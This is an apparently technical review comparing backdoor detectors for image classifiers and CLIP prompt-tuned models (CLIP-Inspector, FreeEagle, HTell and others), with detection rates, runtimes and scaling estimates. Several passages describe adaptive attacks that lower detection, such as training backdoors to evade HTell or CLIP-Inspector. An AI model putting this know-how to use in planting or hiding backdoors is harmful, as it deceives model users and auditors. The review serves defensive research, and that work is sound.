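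An ordinary classifier has a fixed number of outputs. CLIP converts an image and a text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. To classify an image, a user supplies a list of class names and picks the one whose text is most similar to the image. The list can have ten names or thousands, and adding one does not require retraining. Someone scanning CLIP for a backdoor therefore has to choose which names to test, and may leave out the attacker's target.

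Companies can adapt CLIP to their own images by prompt tuning, which changes the wording around the class names but not the two large encoders. In the variant that *CLIP-Inspector* covers, a small network called a meta-net takes each image and generates the surrounding words as numbers. An outside provider that does the tuning can train the meta-net to generate words that favour a target label whenever a trigger is present. One such attack, BadCLIP, succeeded 97% of the time on average even on classes that were not used for tuning. Its trigger is a faint change to the whole image, so searching for a small patch is not a suitable way to find it.

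CLIP-Inspector looks for a single change δ that it can add to any image to get the label t. No colour value may change by more than 4 levels out of 255. Within this limit, it minimises

−average of [similarity(t) − highest similarity among the other labels]

over 1,000 unlabelled photographs that show none of the candidate classes. Because the limit on δ is fixed, the search does not have to shrink a trigger, and it stops after one pass through the photographs, or 32 steps.

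After each run, CLIP-Inspector measures how often the change works on other images and how low the loss was during the search. It converts both numbers into standard deviations from the average over all labels, combines them, and flags a label if the result is more than 2 standard deviations above the average. Unlike in Neural Cleanse, the success rate helps identify the target, because the run is too short to find a working change for every label. In BadCLIP models from four data sets, the change it found worked on 91% of images for the target label and on about 5% for the others.

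CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models (one clean and four backdoored for each of ten data sets). Its area under the ROC curve was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. It wrongly flagged a clean model for aircraft types and missed backdoors in one model for textures and one for satellite images. CLIP had difficulty distinguishing the classes in these three data sets even without a backdoor.

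On ImageNet, it identified the target label in all four backdoored models and flagged no clean labels. But it scanned only 50 of the 1,000 labels, a subset chosen to include the target. An auditor who picked 50 labels at random would include the target 5% of the time. No scan in the experiments covered more than 50 labels.

### The time for 1,000 CLIP labels

CLIP-Inspector scanned 50 labels in less than an hour on an A100 GPU, or at most 72 seconds per label. Neural Cleanse took six hours and Pixel eight, so Pixel's speed advantage did not hold on CLIP either. CLIP-Inspector was faster mostly because it made one pass through the images, while the other two methods made five. For each label, a single pass took about 86 seconds with Neural Cleanse and about 115 with Pixel.

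Scanning 1,000 labels would require 20 times as many runs, which would take up to 20 hours if each run took as long as before. But each run would probably take longer, because the meta-net generates different words for every image, so the text encoder has to process every class name again for each image at every step. With 20 times as many names, this work per run also grows by a factor of 20. If it dominates the running time, the scan would take up to 400 hours, or almost 17 days. The total time would then grow quadratically with the number of labels, even though CLIP-Inspector needs only one run per label.

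A scanner could avoid this by comparing the target with a sample of the other labels at each step. A sample would often be enough because the loss uses only the strongest competing label, but the paper does not report trying this.

As in Neural Cleanse, a longer list would also make the fixed cutoff of 2 less reliable. If scores were normally distributed, about two thirds of clean models would have at least one label above the cutoff in a scan of 50 labels, and practically all would in a scan of 1,000. In the experiments, only one of ten clean models was flagged. This may be because scores were also treated as invalid when the recovered change worked on less than half of the images. That rule appears in the supplement but not in the published algorithm.

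The developers apply this rule inconsistently when they test an attack designed to evade CLIP-Inspector. The attacker trains the model to react only to the exact trigger and to ignore close approximations, which lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%. The developers count eight of ten backdoors as found. On two models, the recovered change succeeded only 31 to 32% of the time, but the developers exclude just one of them. Excluding both would leave seven.

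The developers did not test scheduling or screening, but their results with fewer images give some idea of how a shorter first run might work. For ImageNet's target label, the change recovered from 100 photographs instead of 1,000 still worked on every image. On the ImageNet models, a scanner could probably run all labels on 100 photographs, then finish only the labels with the highest success rates. This would cut the computation to little more than a tenth.

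The same shortcut would be risky on other data. With 100 photographs, success for the target label fell to 15% on flowers, 11% on textures and 1% on human actions. The target might still rank near the top on flowers and textures, since clean labels usually score lower. On human actions it would almost certainly drop out, even though the full run with 1,000 photographs reached 84% and would have found it.

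Label-specific backdoors would be a problem even with full runs. Their triggers work only on images of one source class, and the photographs deliberately show none of the candidate classes. Scanning for these backdoors would require images of each source class and a separate run for every pair. At 72 seconds per run, ImageNet's 999,000 pairs would take more than two years, not counting the extra time for the longer list of names.

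## FreeEagle and HTell: finding a suspect label without inverting a trigger

Pixel, DISTIL and CLIP-Inspector search for a change to an image, so every optimization step runs the whole network. FreeEagle and HTell skip the image and put numbers directly into a later layer, then check whether the remaining layers are biased toward one label. Neither needs clean images, which suits model-sharing platforms, where people often upload models without test data.

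Both methods treat a classifier as two parts. The first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and the second turns that list into a probability for each label. The first part has to convert any trigger, whether a sticker, a colour filter or a faint change to the whole image, into some pattern in the representation, which the second part then has to turn into the target label. A detector that examines only the second part should therefore depend less on what the trigger looks like.

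### FreeEagle: one artificial representation per class

Fu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first of these methods in *FreeEagle* (2023). It starts from an idea close to the one behind K-Arm's clean-image filter, that a backdoored model gives the target label a higher probability than other wrong labels even when there is no trigger. The difference can be as small as 0.01 compared with 0.00001, and it varies from image to image. Fu and colleagues therefore replace real images with an artificial representation of each class:

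1. Split the network at a layer near the middle, or at about the tenth layer if the network has more than 30.
2. For each class c, start from random numbers and find the representation r that minimises L(c, G(r)) + 0.005 · ‖r‖₂. Here G is the second part of the network, L is the cross-entropy loss, and the last term keeps the numbers small. Do this twice and average the results.
3. Feed each class's representation through G and record the probabilities of all the other labels.
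4. Average the probabilities that each label received.
5. Calculate (highest average − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the averages.

The table below uses invented numbers to show step 3 for a five-class model with a backdoor from class 1 to class 3. The probabilities are in thousandths, and the method sets each class's probability for its own label to zero.

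| Representation of | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Label 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Class 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Class 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Class 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The quartiles are 1.2 and 1.6, so the score is (4.8 − 1.6) / 0.4 = 8, and label 3 is the suspect.

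Similar classes can make this formula miss the backdoor. Suppose classes 2 and 4 look alike, and the representation of class 2 gives label 4 a probability of 20 instead of 2. Label 4's average rises to 5.2, Q3 rises to 4.8, and the score drops to 0.11. Fu and colleagues noticed such cases and changed the final score to the distance from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones. The model with similar classes then scores 0.89, still far below the first model's 7.

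Each row of the table tests one class as a possible source against every possible target. The scanner therefore covers all N(N − 1) pairs with 2N optimizations, which is 86 instead of 1,806 for the traffic signs and 2,000 instead of 999,000 for ImageNet. Each optimization also takes less computation than an inversion, because it adjusts a single list of numbers and runs only the later layers.

The averaging in step 4 may weaken the method on large label sets, because a label-specific backdoor raises only one entry in the target label's column. If that entry is 0.01 and all the others are 0.00001, the target's average is about 25 times the other labels' average when there are 43 classes, but only twice as high when there are 1,000. Checking single entries would avoid this but would also flag every pair of similar classes.

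### FreeEagle's detection rates and times

Fu and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger (a small patch, a blended pattern and a filter) on four data sets with 10 to 43 classes. Each range in the table runs from the kind of trigger that was hardest to detect to the easiest. FreeEagle flagged between 1% and 5% of the clean models.

| Data set | Classes | FreeEagle, universal | FreeEagle, label-specific | Neural Cleanse, label-specific | FreeEagle, seconds | Neural Cleanse, seconds |
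|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 79 to 97% | 70 to 78% | 13 to 28% | 18 | 1,913 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 73 to 98% | 71 to 74% | 2 to 7% | 81 | 4,412 |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 86 to 99% | 73 to 78% | 0% | 602 | 6,041 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99 to 100% | 76 to 89% | 4 to 33% | 1,058 | 36,124 |

Neural Cleanse had low detection rates on label-specific backdoors, as one would expect from a universal scan. FreeEagle found most of these backdoors without searching any label pair separately. It did best on the data set with the most classes, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to the outlier test having more labels to compare.

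These rates depend on a threshold that Fu and colleagues set separately for each data set and kind of trigger, using 30% of the models, but someone scanning an unknown model does not know which kind of trigger to expect. When they used one threshold for all their models, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoors and flagged 4% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse detected 28% of the backdoors.

The table may also overstate FreeEagle's speed advantage over Neural Cleanse, because Fu and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the full training set. ABS was faster than FreeEagle on all four data sets. FreeEagle still loops over classes, as CLIP-Inspector does, and took about 30 seconds per class on the ImageNet subset to check for both types of backdoor. At that rate, 1,000 classes would take a little over eight hours.

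FreeEagle did much worse in a later re-test. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* reports that it detected 35% of 1,350 backdoored models and flagged 12.5% of the clean ones. The paper presents a competing detector, HTell, but that may not be the only reason for the gap. The attacks were more varied, and they usually poisoned 10% of the training images, half the rate that Fu and colleagues used for universal backdoors. The re-test also seems to count a detection only if the method names the right target label, which would lower the detection rate but cannot explain the extra false alarms.

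### HTell: random numbers into the prediction head

HTell examines only the prediction head, usually the last one or few layers, and does no optimization at all. For a head with a single layer, the logit of label i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the representation, wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. A trigger changes h to h + δ. For the backdoor to work, the target label t has to beat every other label j by some margin Δ:

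(wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > Δ

On an image of another class, the first term is strongly negative when j is the true class, so the other two terms have to outweigh it. Early in training, δ is nearly at right angles to wₜ and contributes little. Training can increase its contribution by enlarging the target's weights or turning them towards δ, or it can compensate by raising bₜ. HTell's developers argue that such changes tend to enlarge or distort the region of representations that the head assigns to t, so random representations land there more often.

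The scan goes as follows:

1. Send 32 images of random noise through the first part of the network to see what range of values the head normally receives.
2. Draw random lists of numbers from a matching distribution. This is usually uniform between 0 and 1 if the values are never negative, and a normal distribution around zero otherwise.
3. Feed them to the head and average the probability that each label receives.
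4. Report a backdoor if the highest average is above a threshold, and name that label as the target.

For one type of network, the developers replace the average in step 3 with the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives more weight to the lists that activate a label strongly.

If the head treated all labels equally, each would average 0.1 with ten classes and 0.023 with 43. In one experiment, the thresholds for these two cases were 0.179 and 0.081, so a threshold chosen for one label set may not suit another. The developers chose the settings using 570 models they had trained themselves, 85 clean and 485 backdoored. HTell can scan a model without images of its classes, but it first needs similar models labelled as clean or backdoored.

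### HTell's accuracy and speed

The main test covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models. The times for Neural Cleanse come from a smaller sample of the same models.

| Data set | Classes | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged | HTell, milliseconds | Neural Cleanse, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 100% | 0% | 1.3 | 231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.4% | 2.7% | 8.5 | 377 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 13 | 4,230 |
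| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 15 | over 86,400 |

Overall, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoors, flagged 2.1% of the clean models and took 12.7 milliseconds per model. On the smaller sample, Neural Cleanse detected 47% of the backdoors and flagged 15% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse did well on small patches but missed most of the more complex triggers.

HTell is fast because it tests every label at once with one batch of random numbers, which never passes through the rest of the network. FreeEagle took 1,778 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, more than 100,000 times as long as HTell. Exactly how much slower Neural Cleanse was is uncertain, because the developers say they ran it only for the "putative target class" on the two largest data sets, and it is unclear whether the times reflect this.

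The 12.7 milliseconds don't include the time spent training the 570 models. If each took ten minutes on a GPU (an assumed figure), training them all would take about four days. That is little time for a platform with thousands of similar models, but someone with a single model of an unusual design would have to train comparable models before scanning it.

The developers also ran an even faster detector, DQ, which checks only the average weights in the last layer. It took 0.22 milliseconds, but it detected 58% of the backdoors and flagged 15.5% of the clean models. This supports their view that training can strengthen the target label in several ways, so checking any single property of the weights will miss some backdoors.

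Poisoning fewer training images makes the signal somewhat weaker. On CIFAR-10, HTell found all 48 backdoors when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, 46 at 5%, and 43 at 1%.

For all-to-all attacks, in which no single label stands out, a variant called HTell-SIM compares the responses of all labels with their average in clean models. It detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and flagged eight of 210 clean models. On attacks that leave the training labels unchanged, it detected 86 of 88 backdoors but flagged three of 30 clean models. It does not identify a target label in either case. The printed rule flags a model if its cosine with the clean average is above a threshold. This presumably means cosine distance, because a threshold on cosine similarity would flag the models most like clean ones.

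The HTell paper gives no separate results for backdoors tied to one source class. FreeEagle detected these less often than universal backdoors. A backdoor tied to one source class has to outweigh only that class's features, so it may enlarge the target's region less than a universal one would.

### Scanning without a recovered trigger

FreeEagle and HTell output a score and usually a label, but no trigger pattern. A user with a recovered trigger can stamp it onto images to check whether it works, and look at it to judge whether it is a natural feature like the dog's nose. K-Arm's two-direction test also needs triggers. Fu and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse can use its recovered trigger to remove a backdoor by retraining the network on stamped images with their correct labels.

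A high score alone is weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, classes with strong or unusual features of their own can get high detection scores even in clean models. A recovered trigger would help a user recognise some of these cases, but a column average or a mean probability does not show what caused the high score.

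*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) removes backdoors without reconstructing a trigger made of pixels. For each label, it finds the shortest vector that, when added to the representation of every clean image, makes the last layer choose that label. It then suspects the label whose vector is unusually short. For six attacks on data sets with 10, 43 and 200 classes, the shortest vector always belonged to the true target. With 200 classes, that vector's length was 4.2 to 6.9 standard deviations below the average, while no other label's was more than 2.6 below.

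They then retrain the network to classify images correctly after this list is added to the images' representations. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% and lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. Unlike FreeEagle and HTell, the method needs clean images, and the experiments used 5% of the training data. It also looks for one shift that works on all classes, so it has the same difficulty with label-specific backdoors as a universal inversion. Iwahana and colleagues' guarantee that a suitable list exists requires the representation to contain at least as many numbers as there are labels. A ResNet-18 representation contains 512 numbers, so the guarantee would not cover a ResNet-18 with 1,000 labels.

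### Attacks that weaken the signal

These methods can detect a backdoor only if it affects the layers they examine. It can do so even when the attacker never modifies the head. HTell detected 119 of 120 classifiers in which the attacker planted the backdoor in the first part of the network and the user then trained a new head on other data.

Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle against two attacks designed by someone who knows how it works. The first lowered its detection rate only from 99% to 93% on the traffic signs and from 88% to 82% on CIFAR-10. The second lowered it to 44% on the traffic signs and 43% on CIFAR-10, but at that setting the traffic-sign backdoor worked on only about 5% of triggered images.

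HTell was easier to evade. One attack cut its detection rate to 54% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on the traffic signs, but lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. A second attack cut detection to 11% and 5%, lowered accuracy by less than a point, and left the backdoor as effective as before. Moving HTell's test to an earlier layer raised detection of the second attack to 92% and 89%. The paper does not report how many clean models this version flagged, and an attacker who expected the change could adapt again. A clean result from HTell is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knows how HTell works.

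### Nominating a few labels for full inversion

A scanner could use these scores to choose which labels to invert. At 221 seconds per ImageNet label, inverting five suspect labels would take 18 minutes, compared with 61 hours for all 1,000. Searching for a label-specific backdoor would take longer, because each suspect target has 999 possible source classes. Checking one target would take 61 hours and checking five would take almost 13 days, compared with seven years for all pairs.

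FreeEagle's table could narrow the search further, because the largest entries in a column point to likely source classes. Testing five targets with ten sources each would take 50 runs, or about three hours, in addition to the eight hours for FreeEagle. HTell gives no information about the source class.

Nominating a label should be easier than detecting a backdoor, since the true target only has to be near the top of the list. In a test of HTell without a fixed threshold, the strongest response was on the true target in 96 to 98% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and almost all of the traffic-sign models. Neither the FreeEagle paper nor the HTell paper reports how often the target is among the top five, which a shortlist would depend on, and neither tests models with more than 200 classes.

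Neither group tested its score as a first step before inversion, and a search found no other paper that does. The closest match, *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), identifies the label differently. It takes about 1% of the clean data and trains the model to misclassify those images until the model's accuracy is close to random guessing. The backdoor mostly survives because it is largely independent of the features the model uses for ordinary images. The damaged model then gives the target label to almost any image, and Neural Cleanse inverts a trigger for that label alone.

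Li and colleagues report that this improved Neural Cleanse's detection rate and reduced the number of runs to one. Their image experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 20-class subset of ImageNet, so the reduction in computation was at most 20-fold before counting the extra training.

A clean model also has a label it predicts most often after the same treatment, so the scanner still has to check whether the recovered trigger is suspiciously small. As with pre-selection, the outlier test needs other labels for comparison.

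It is also unclear how much a nomination step would add to K-Arm. Inversion already needs clean images, and K-Arm's filter can use them to shortlist labels with a single pass per image. The better reason to add FreeEagle or HTell is that they may fail on different models than the filter does. In the round 4 model where the filter dropped the true pair, a second score might have kept it. Scanning every label that either method nominates would lower the risk of missing the target but would also lengthen the shortlist. Reese and colleagues recommend combining inversion with complementary methods in general, though they did not test this pairing.

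A large platform could instead use inversion to check only the models that HTell flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. At the published rates, HTell would scan them all in about two minutes and flag 99 backdoored models and 209 clean ones, so about two thirds of the flags would be false. Running inversion on the suspect label in each flagged model would take about 19 hours at 221 seconds per run.

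Finding a small working trigger would then be good evidence that the alarm was correct. Failing to find one would not show that the model is clean, because Neural Cleanse missed more than half of the backdoored models in HTell's comparison, including many that HTell detected.
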